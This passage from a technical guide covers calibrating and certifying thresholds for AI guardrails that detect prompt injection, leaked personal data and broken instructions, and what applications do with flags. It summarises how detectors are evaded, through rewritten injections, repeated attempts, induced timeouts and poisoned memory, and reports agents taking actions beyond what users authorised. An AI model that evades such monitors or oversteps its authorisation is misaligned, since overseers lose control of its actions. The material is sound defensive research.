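| Haiku with a 95% threshold | 84.4% | 0.53% | 65% |
| Haiku, then Opus | 90.0% | 0.00% | 0% |

The second stage added only about 0.02 cents per document to the cost of using Haiku alone. Unlike a higher threshold, a better model can clear harmless texts that Haiku has flagged with high confidence.

### When the costs are unknown

Many operators can't estimate the cost of a leaked address or a hijacked agent. They can instead limit the false-positive rate (FPR), set a recall target or limit the share of traffic flagged.

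To apply a limit on the false positive rate, the developer scores a sample of harmless outputs and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share flagged within the limit, since a lower threshold catches more violations. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit for a search system that passes web pages to a language model. Its detector combines a page's relevance with signs of search manipulation and injected instructions into a score. The system skips any page that scores above the threshold and takes the next one in the ranking.

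The detector's threshold was set at 0.973853, which had the highest recall of any threshold that withheld at most 0.5% of harmless pages in a calibration set. It withheld 0.498% of the harmless pages and caught 80.4% of the attack pages. The detector and threshold were then frozen before being tested on 300 new queries. Across three search methods, the system withheld between 0.59% and 0.65% of harmless pages, slightly above the 0.5% limit.

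The excess may be due to chance or to differences between the two sets of queries. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many harmless pages they used for calibration, so readers can't estimate the role of chance. They could measure the excess only because they had fixed the threshold in advance. A threshold chosen on the test queries would have met the limit there by design. Fixing the threshold in advance is still not enough to formally guarantee that it will meet the limit.

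The 0.5% limit may have been stricter than necessary. A wrongly withheld page does little harm when the next result replaces it, and a standard measure of ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.0018. With one of the search methods, the attack page reached the model in 16% of cases, down from 94%. A looser limit might have blocked more attack pages, but Zhou and colleagues report only one threshold.

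An FPR limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed violation is than a wrongful block. In the invented service, a limit of 1% puts the threshold at 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 would avoid 909 wrongful blocks but miss 30 more violations, or about 30 wrongful blocks avoided per violation missed. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch seven more violations but add 8,991 wrongful blocks, or about 1,284 per violation caught. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore the best of the three only if a missed violation is between 30 and 1,284 times as bad as a wrongful block. An operator who can't give an exact ratio may still be able to say whether it falls in that range.

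If violations became ten times rarer, the range would be about 300 to 13,000. An FPR limit doesn't adjust for this, so a limit that was right before could become too loose.

A recall target makes sense when missing a violation is the main concern, but a small increase in the target can greatly increase the number of flags. In the example, a target of 90% also puts the threshold at 0.7, with 1,089 flags, while a target of 95% requires lowering it to 0.3, with 10,087 flags.

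*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with fast models used to decide whether a more expensive language model needs to run. The fast models were supposed to skip questions for which a search had found nothing relevant, while skipping at most 5% of the answerable ones. A perfect model could have avoided 58% of the calls to the expensive model. Under the 5% limit, one fast model avoided 7.6% and Jev avoided 20.2%.

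Developers also need many known violations to set a recall target. If a detector's true recall is 95%, its measured recall has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 violations and 1.1 with 400. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* recommends using either several hundred violations or a safety margin, and choosing the threshold on a separate set of data.

An operator can choose a threshold without labeled data by limiting the share of outputs that are flagged. If a service produces 100,000 outputs a day and its reviewers can handle 500, the operator can choose a threshold that flags 0.5% of recent traffic. Google's Model Armor has an "Inspect only" mode that records flags without blocking anything, so an operator can measure this rate before blocking affects users. But the operator can't tell from the flag rate alone how many flags are correct.

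Hsu and Berlin tried using a flag-rate limit instead of an FPR limit for their personal-data detectors. They treated every flag in the 100,000 WildChat conversations as false, although some were correct. By their labels, 0.41% of the conversations contain a phone number. Even with no false positives, a phone-number detector would have to miss about three quarters of those conversations to meet a flag-rate limit of 0.1%.

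Some detectors couldn't meet the 0.1% flag-rate limit at any threshold, because they gave the maximum score to too many conversations. A 0.5% limit worked better but still penalised detectors with high recall, because their correct flags counted towards it. Hsu and Berlin's own detector had the highest recall in 12 of 14 comparisons under the 0.5% flag-rate limit and in all 14 under a 0.5% FPR limit. A flag-rate limit is a sensible way to control workload, but it is a poor substitute for an FPR limit when violations are common.

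### Separate thresholds for checks and categories

Injection, personal-data and adherence checks make different kinds of errors, which vary in severity. The invented severity values below show how much the threshold can vary, even if every score is a calibrated probability.

| Violation and response | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful response | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bank transfer, block the call | 500 | 5 | 1% |
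| Card number in a reply, mask it | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| First name in a reply, mask it | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Reply over its word limit, write it again | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A single threshold of 1% would make the application rewrite many replies that were already short enough, while a threshold of 50% would let through a transfer with a 49% chance of being an attack. The right threshold depends on both the violation and the application's response to it. If the application blocked the whole reply instead of masking a card number, the harm from a false positive might be 20 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from 0.5% to 9%.

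The table also shows why personal data needs more than one threshold. Exposing a card number usually does more harm than exposing a first name, but masking either by mistake may do about the same harm. Mistaken masking does more harm in some applications, such as maths lessons, where fractions can look like dates.

Loosening the FPR limit also raises recall more for some categories than for others. When Hsu and Berlin raised the limit from 0.1% to 0.5%, the recall of Fastino's detector on AI4Privacy rose from 57% to 82% for card numbers, but only from 98.2% to 99.7% for email addresses. An operator who can tolerate some false flags should therefore allow more of them for card numbers than for email addresses.

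Some products let developers set a different threshold for each type of personal data. Microsoft's sample request lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 for US social security numbers, and Google Cloud lets developers set a minimum likelihood for each type. Microsoft warns in its *Transparency note for Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* that a threshold may behave differently from one category to another, and advises testing with real data. Two categories may therefore need different thresholds on their raw scores even when mistakes are equally serious in both.

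Separate thresholds also make it more serious to mistake one category for another, such as a card number for a phone number. If a detector often confuses two categories, it is safer to use the lower threshold for both.

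## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold that met a limit on past cases can exceed it on new ones, as the web-page filter in *SearchInject* did slightly. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold with a small correction for this, and its mathematical guarantee holds even if the detector is inaccurate or badly calibrated. But the guarantee requires future cases to resemble the labelled ones used to set the threshold, and attackers keep changing their methods.

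### Counting misses, plus one

Suppose an operator has n labelled attacks that the detector didn't see in training. The operator sets a limit α on the share of attacks that may get through. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the attacks that score below it, then picks the most permissive threshold for which:

(attacks let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 attacks and a limit of 5%, the left side can be at most 10/200, so at most nine attacks may get through. If no scores are tied, the threshold is the tenth-lowest attack score.

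The added 1 stands for the next attack, which the formula counts as a miss. If the next attack comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The attack gets through only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of happening.

Even with no misses, the left side is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 attacks. With fewer, the operator can't show that any threshold meets the limit and would have to block everything.

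The meaning of the limit depends on which cases the operator counts. If the operator counts only attacks, it limits the share of attacks missed. *CORA* (2026) applies the same formula to all the actions proposed by agents that operate phone apps, and limits the share that are both harmful and carried out. If 0.1% of proposed actions were harmful, a guardrail that allowed everything would meet a 1% limit. Blocked actions also count in the total, so if a guardrail allowed one action in five, up to 5% of the actions carried out could be harmful under the same 1% limit.

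### On average, or with 95% confidence

The 5% miss rate in the example is an average over all the sets of 199 attacks the operator might have collected. A set with unusually obvious attacks produces a threshold that is too permissive. The true miss rate has a 46% chance of being above 5%, and a 10% chance of being above 7%.

A stronger guarantee keeps the true rate within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. The operator calculates an upper bound on the true rate and requires the bound to be within the limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses Hoeffding's bound:

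upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the risk is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 4.3%, even when there are no errors in 1,000 cases.

Hoeffding's bound works for any error measure between 0 and 1, including partial errors, so it has to allow for the worst case. When each case is either a miss or not, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter. It is the true miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few misses as were observed. For 1,000 cases with no misses, that rate is 0.3%.

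| Guarantee | Misses allowed among 199 attacks at a 5% limit | Attacks needed for a 1% limit, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 9 | 99 |
| 95% confidence, exact bound | 4 | 299 |
| 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound | No threshold passes | 18,445 |

The exact bound is the better choice for a guardrail that either catches an attack or misses it. The average guarantee may be enough if an occasional bad threshold would do little harm.

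*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of guarantee in monitors that check text as a model produces it. Both monitors kept false alarms within the limit. On maths solutions, the monitor with the average guarantee caught more errors because its threshold was less strict.

The guarantee covered only false alarms, so the share of harmful outputs caught depended on the detector. A detector trained specifically for one dataset caught close to 100% of the harmful outputs in it. With Llama Guard, a general safety model, the share stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

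### A separate limit for each kind of field

Some fields in a tool call are more dangerous than others. An email's body may reasonably draw on a web page, but a web page should never determine who receives a payment. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue that one overall limit can hide failures in the dangerous fields because the harmless ones outnumber them.

In their data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as payment recipients. If every violation occurred in a target field, an overall limit of 1% would allow attackers to change 1% / 0.12, or about 8%, of the targets. In a test on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, every attacked target field got through, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within a 10% limit.

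The role-stratified method sorts fields into roles, such as targets, credentials, commands and content, and applies the conformal formula to each role separately. A field's score is its similarity to untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request, so an account number copied from a web page scores high. If the score is above the role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the call or asks a person.

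Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of agents built on six models. The table shows averages for their method and simpler defenses. One of the simpler defenses is modelled on PACT, an earlier system that traces the source of each field's value.

| Defense | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if calls are blocked | Tasks completed if values are restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
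|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed per-field threshold, modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The overall limit was 10%, much looser than the limits for dangerous roles, so the comparison between those two defenses isn't quite fair. A fairer test limited violations in target fields to 1% for every method. The four methods with a single threshold exceeded that on at least some models, while separate limits kept violations at 0.3% or less. But the defense modelled on PACT stopped most attacks while interfering with far fewer harmless fields, so many operators might prefer it.

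Low limits are hard to certify for rare roles because they have few calibration fields. Credentials had at most 22 for any model, so the lowest limit that could be certified was 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified a 1% limit for the group. No credential violations occurred in the tests, but pooling brings back the problem that a limit for the whole group may not hold for each role in it. If credentials made up 5% of the group, attackers could change 20% of them without exceeding the group's limit.

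The limits also count fields that nobody attacked. In this data, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked, so including the rest made little difference. On a service where attackers reach only 1% of target fields, a guardrail could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which most services would need.

### Certifying a prompt when there is no score

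Some judges answer only "block" or "allow", and some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so there is sometimes no score to compare with a threshold. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the judge's prompt instead.

Their simpler method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training examples. It tests each prompt on separate attacks and calculates an exact upper bound on the share of them missed. It then chooses the prompt that allows the most harmless inputs among those whose bound is within the limit.

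Testing 20 prompts gives 20 chances for a bad one to pass by luck. CPS limits the total chance of this to 10% by allowing each prompt a 0.5% chance. Deepset, a small collection of injections, provides 149 attacks for certification. If the limit on the share of attacks missed is 10%, a prompt tested alone could miss nine of them and still pass, but one tested among 20 could miss only five. None of the CPS prompts passed on Deepset at this limit.

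The second method, CRISP, uses the test results to write better prompts. In each round, it rewrites a certified prompt to allow more harmless inputs and an uncertified one to catch more attacks. Repeated testing could tailor the prompts to the attacks used for certification, so CRISP restricts how much each test reveals and stops when the total reaches a set limit. CRISP certified a prompt in each of the twelve injection settings, compared with eight for CPS.

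The table shows results on BIPIA, the benchmark of attacks inserted in documents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 90% |
| CRISP, 10% limit | 2% | 58% |
| CRISP, 20% limit | 11% | 86% |
| CRISP, 30% limit | 20% | 86% |

All the certified prompts stayed within their limits on test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with limits of 20% and 30%. CRISP certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 met their limits on test data. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be. The splits all came from the same collection, so they don't test the prompts on new kinds of attack.

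The prompt certified at 20% also blocks 14% of harmless inputs, so nearly all its flags would be false where attacks are rare.

### When the limit is out of reach

Sometimes an operator can meet a limit only by withholding many outputs. Suppose 24% of a model's answers are wrong and the operator wants at most 10% of the released answers to be wrong. A perfect detector would withhold only wrong answers, but it would still have to withhold enough of them to bring the share down to 10%. If μ is the original error rate, the minimum share withheld is:

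(μ − α) / (1 − α) = 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6%

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. With limits of 20% or less, Kotte certified 51 combinations using Hoeffding's bound, 72 using a bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, and 80 (11%) using a method based on sequential betting. In the main experiment, no certified combination exceeded its limit on the test data.

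So few combinations passed partly because many of the scores did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A perfect score could have separated them even where error rates were high, so a better score would help more than a tighter bound.

These weren't guardrail tasks, but the same minimum applies to a check on instruction adherence. If 30% of replies break an instruction and the limit is 5%, the system has to withhold at least 26% of them. Improving the model or its prompt would make more sense than looking for a better threshold.

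### Dividing a limit among several stages

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that pass a question to a larger model when a smaller model's confidence is too low. Only one stage can accept an answer to each question, so the stages' risks add up to the total risk. An operator can therefore divide the overall risk limit among the stages and apply the conformal formula to each.

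The calculation has to use all questions, not just those a stage accepts. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of those are wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only two percentage points to the total risk.

Limits on misses also add up across guardrails, as false-positive limits do across categories. Three guardrails that each miss violations in at most 1% of all outputs can together miss them in up to 3%.

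Dividing a risk limit among stages makes certification harder. With a 1% limit split equally among three stages, each stage needs at least 299 calibration cases, compared with 99 when the limit applies to the system as a whole. In one test on maths questions, the corrected risks of the three stages totalled 18.2%, well below the overall limit of 25%. The system still failed certification, by one wrong answer, because the last stage had a risk of 3.12% against its own limit of 3.07%.

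In Sun and colleagues' main comparison, which uses an error limit of 45%, the middle model alone made fewer errors at lower cost than the certified system on all three datasets. If no stage is confident enough, the system falls back to the most confident answer. Errors in these fallback answers don't count towards the guaranteed limit, so the operator has to test the fallback separately.

### Attackers and changing traffic

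All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The conformal formula requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the example of a developer who hires attackers at random from a fixed pool. The assumption holds if later attackers come from the same pool. They can change tactics during a conversation without breaking it, because each whole conversation counts as one case.

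Conf-Guard ends a conversation when a score indicates a jailbreak. When the test attacks were similar to those used for calibration, it met its limits even with 15 calibration conversations, although the strictest useful limit with so few is 1/16, or 6.25%. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on some attack strategies and tested it on others, it met its limits in most but not all cases.

Real attackers can do more than switch to another known strategy. Biswas, whose tests showed how badly a fixed threshold can fail on new types of attack, also rewrote injections as innocent-looking prose without using knowledge of the detectors' internals. The detectors missed close to 100% of the rewritten attacks, some of which still worked on the target models.

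Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. With a prompt from GEPA, an ordinary prompt optimizer, 80% of the attacks got through in at least one variant. With the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, at most 7% did, or two of the 30. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and 30 attacks are too few for a precise estimate.

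Rahman and colleagues give a formula for how much a change in cases can weaken the guarantee:

new risk ≤ α + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability among the old cases and its probability among the new ones. If a tenth of future attacks were completely new and the rest were like the old ones, TV would be 10%, so a 1% limit could become 11%. An operator can't know this distance before seeing the new attacks.

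In their own tests, the separate limits for each role held in all eight changed conditions without recalibration, but separate thresholds set without the conformal correction did just as well. So the limits held because dangerous fields were treated separately, and probably also because the thresholds were strict, since the method interfered with so many harmless fields.

Recalibrating on new labelled attacks can restore the guarantee, but the system may then change or block much of the harmless text. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text available to the detector, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Recalibration kept violations within the limit only by changing or blocking 84% of harmless fields.

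When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Updating the threshold after each result didn't help. The published update rule lowers the threshold after errors, which releases more outputs, so this result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. A different monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 cases, but it needed feedback on whether every output was correct, including those it withheld, and few guardrails receive that much feedback.

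When attacks change, a certified threshold meets its limit for the kinds of attack used in calibration but guarantees nothing about other kinds. A guarantee on false positives is more dependable, because ordinary users have no reason to disguise their requests and harmless examples are easy to collect. With the exact bound, 598 harmless outputs with no false flags are enough to certify a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% with 95% confidence. The operator still has to recalibrate after adding a tool or entering a new market, since either can change the harmless traffic.

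## What happens after an output is flagged

A flag prevents harm only if the application responds to it. The right response depends on the violation, the detector's confidence and how much trouble a false flag would cause.

| Response | Suited to | Harm it prevents | Cost to the user of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact the span | Personal data in a reply | Exposure of the identifier | A missing name or number |
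| Generate the reply again | A broken rule on length, format or content | A reply that breaks the rule | A few seconds' delay |
| Return a fixed safe reply | A serious disclosure or a forbidden promise | Any harm from the original reply | No answer |
| Drop the tool output | Instructions planted in a page or record | The agent following them | Missing information, and perhaps a failed task |
| Stop the task | Repeated suspicious actions | Further actions by a hijacked agent | Unfinished work |
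| Ask the user to confirm | An action the user may or may not want | An unwanted payment or deletion | An interruption |
| Send to a reviewer | Serious but uncertain cases | Whatever the reviewer catches | A wait of minutes or hours |
| Log only | Minor violations and untested detectors | None directly | None |

### Redacting, rewriting and blocking

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking, which replaces personal data with a tag such as {NAME}, and blocking, which replaces the content with a fixed message. Masking keeps the rest of a reply useful, but it works less well in a tool call because the tool may need the real data, such as a delivery address. Masking may also leave the original data in the application's logs. For this reason, the monitoring company Datadog has a rule that AWS agents must block sensitive data instead of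 masking it.

A reply that breaks an instruction is usually worth generating again, with the failed requirement named in the new prompt. Portkey, which makes software that sits between applications and models, also suggests switching to another model. But retrying doesn't catch the faulty replies that the judge misses. Suppose 30% of replies break a rule, and the judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of every 1,000 first attempts, 665 compliant replies and 60 faulty ones pass, so 8.3% of the passing replies break the rule. If later attempts are like the first, that share stays the same however often the application retries. Naming the requirement lowers it if the next attempt becomes more likely to comply. The application also needs a limit on attempts and a fixed reply for when it reaches that limit.

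Blocked text can cause trouble later if it stays in the conversation history, because the application resends the history to the model on every turn. OpenAI advises developers to add a user's message to the history only after it passes the checks.

### Tool outputs and actions

Dropping a flagged tool output keeps any injection in it from reaching the agent, but a false flag can make the task fail. Liu points out that this would happen with a harmless password confirmation that PIGuard scored 1.00. The password has already changed, so an agent that never receives the confirmation might change it again or tell the user that the change failed.

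A gentler response is to pass the output on with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A detector scans files, web pages and other tool outputs. If one appears to contain an injection, the system adds a warning to the agent's context and tells the agent to keep to the user's request. A false positive then does little harm, but a real injection still reaches the agent. Claude Code therefore uses a separate classifier to check risky actions before they run.

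Anthropic commissioned an outside test of 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). No attack succeeded against three Claude models with these protections on, but only 0.09% succeeded with them off, so the test can't show how much the protections help. The same test gives better evidence for automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

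When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

Stopping a task halfway can itself cause harm. If the shop's agent has cancelled order 123 and a guardrail then stops it before the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. It is safer to check both steps before the agent carries out either.

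### When the detector itself fails

A detector can time out, go offline or return a verdict that the application can't read. A guardrail fails open if it then lets the output through, and fails closed if it blocks the output. OpenAI uses the potentially misleading names "fail-safe" mode for failing open and "fail-secure" mode for failing closed.

Failing open can also be hard to notice. If the content filter for Microsoft's hosted models is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message in the field for filter results, so an application that doesn't read this field will treat the reply as if it had been filtered.

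By default, the security company Arcjet lets text through when its direct text check can't be completed, but its wrapper for tool calls refuses any call it can't check. This is sensible because an unchecked bank transfer can do more harm than an unchecked reply to a customer.

Without a score, the best estimate of the probability of a violation is the prevalence, say 0.1%. If the worst likely problem in the reply is a disclosed first name, rated as a harm of 2, and sending no reply is rated as a harm of 5, then the expected harm is 0.002 from sending the reply and about 5 from blocking it, so the reply should be sent.

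A transfer can usually wait until the detector is working again. If the delay costs 0.2, holding the transfer has the lowest cost. Using the earlier costs of 500 for a missed attack and 5 for a wrongful block, the expected cost is 0.5 for letting it through and about 5 for blocking it, so failing open is again the better choice if the transfer can't wait.

Attackers may also be able to cause the failure, for instance by sending a text so long that the detector times out. If 2% of the transfers that arrive during failures were attacks, letting a transfer through would cost 10 on average, and even blocking it would cost less.

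A reply that might contain another customer's card number needs more protection. The application can check for card numbers itself, using a pattern and a checksum, so this check still works when an outside service is down. If a judge returns an unreadable verdict, the application can ask once more and treat the check as failed if the second verdict is also unreadable. Software that looks only for the word "violation" would count every unreadable verdict as harmless and unintentionally let the reply through.

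### Checking a reply before or after display

Many applications stream a reply, showing it piece by piece while the model writes. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options. By default, the library holds the reply until every check finishes. With streaming on, the output checks run while the user reads, so a violation may appear briefly before a check catches it.

Buffering is a compromise between the two. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the guardrail scans each chunk of text before the user receives it. A faster mode sends chunks immediately, so when it finds a violation it can block only the chunks that follow. This mode doesn't support masking, since the user may already have read the data. With Portkey, the verdict on a streamed reply is only informational, and the application has to decide what to do about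 text already on the screen.

Checking a reply after it is displayed can limit further exposure but can't undo a disclosure. An application should hold back replies that might contain other people's data or make binding promises until they have been checked. A judge needs the complete reply to check some requirements, such as whether it ends with the case number, but code can flag an overlong reply as soon as it passes the limit.

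Small chunks reduce the delay but require more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for agents, so a 1,000-character reply needs about 20 checks. If the detector scores each chunk alone, it may miss a card number that is split across two chunks.

### How false alarms add up

If a harmless task goes through n checks with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is:

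1 − (1 − FPR)^n

With an FPR of 1% and 20 checks, this gives the 18% chance mentioned earlier. The table shows how quickly the chance grows.

| FPR per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% | 35.9% | 83.1% | over 99.9% |

To interrupt at most 1% of harmless tasks with 20 checks each, a detector would need an FPR of about 0.05%.

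Real errors aren't fully independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one record tends to flag similar ones. The formula predicts that PIGuard would stop about 71% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%. Differences in task length also explain some of this gap.

A false flag does much less harm if the agent can try another approach, because the agent then usually needs only one retry. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Even that rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each false flag ended the session.

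At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Three refusals in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that needs a blocked step may propose several versions of it, and the classifier may refuse them all.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger detector

A cascade uses a cheap detector for every output and passes only some cases to a more expensive one. Suppose the cheap detector costs 1 per output, the expensive one costs 4, and the cheap one passes on the 20% of cases it is least certain about:

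average cost = 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.8

The cascade costs 55% less than using the expensive detector for every case. It saves money as long as it sends fewer than 75% of cases to that detector.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests this idea on ten benchmarks of harmful content with 18 guard models from four families, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The models' expected calibration error ranged from 6% to 28% before correction. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought it below 2.5% in most cases. In the same paper, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter model came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less to run. If cost rises in proportion to size, the smaller model must have sent about 20% of cases to the larger one, as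 in the example.

This is good evidence that a cascade can save money, but a loss of one percentage point in accuracy could matter a great deal when violations are rare. If only 0.1% of outputs are violations, missing all of them lowers accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, so an operator has to compare recall and false positives too. The benchmarks cover harmful content in general, not personal data or instruction adherence.

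Calibration matters because a cascade uses the guard's confidence to determine which cases to escalate. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard with and without calibration training, setting each version's confidence threshold so that it decided at least 80% of the development cases without escalation. On three other benchmarks, the calibrated version decided about three quarters of cases and the uncalibrated one only about two fifths. If the small guard costs 1 unit per case and the model it escalates to costs 4, the average cost per case would be about 2.0 units with calibration training and 3.4 without it. An uncalibrated guard can still have a high F1 on the cases it decides if those are only the easy ones.

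Some detectors produce almost no uncertain cases to pass to a second stage. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gives nearly every output a score of 0 or 1, so it would make a poor first stage, though it might work as the second.

Claude Code's action classifier sends every flagged action for a second check, rather than selecting the uncertain cases. A model first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested this process on real tool calls, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

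| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only clear flags, so it reduces false positives but cannot catch a dangerous action that the quick check missed. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, adding the reasoning stage would prevent about 809 wrongful blocks per 10,000 actions and miss about one more dangerous action. Adding it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than roughly 800 times as bad as a wrongful block. This estimate is rough because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

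In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A person might have made the same mistake, but could also have asked what the user meant.

### What reviewers can handle

*READY or Not* (2026) emphasises that when a system sends cases to people, its reliability depends on the whole review process. Review thresholds determine the workload. In the invented service with 100,000 outputs a day, a threshold of 0.7 produces 1,089 flags, which take about 36 hours to review at two minutes each. Four reviewers working 7.5 hours each can review 900 a day, so the backlog grows by 189 a day. After five days, a new case waits more than a full working day.

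Moderation API's *Thresholds* describes a tool that shows how a new setting would change the queue before the operator saves it. The operator also needs a rule for cases that wait too long. As when a detector fails, a transfer should stay on hold, but a low-risk reply can go out.

Reviewers also need to see the requirement and its source to judge an adherence flag, and the user's request and the action's likely effects to judge a suspicious action. Approval prompts often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

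*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone.

Anthropic's action classifier did worse at judging unauthorised actions when its input included the agent's own messages and the tool outputs. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. An agent's explanation may also sway human reviewers, although this test didn't involve people.

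A system can reduce the number of approval prompts by asking users to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this design in its survey of approval systems. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because users pay more attention to plans, or because plans need more changes.

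### How accurate are people?

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total caught to 943, or 89.6%.

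Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as their workload grows, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Fatigue may not be the only cause. Each tester received just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

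The study probably understates what a careful reviewer can do, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. Nearly all their prompts were also harmless, whereas a guardrail would send a reviewer only suspicious cases. A separate caveat is that Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on users to approve every action.

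Human reviewers did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), where researchers tried to plant harmful rules in an agent's long-term memory. Of 60 attempts, 13 got past the automated checks, and the reviewers found and removed all 13. One rule was never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files, which is easy to recognise as dangerous. With so few cases, the reviewers' true detection rate could be as low as about 79%.

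Errors are harder to notice when the output looks like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often very confident while missing the defects, partly because they made only general checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A list of requirements may therefore speed up adherence reviews without making them more accurate.

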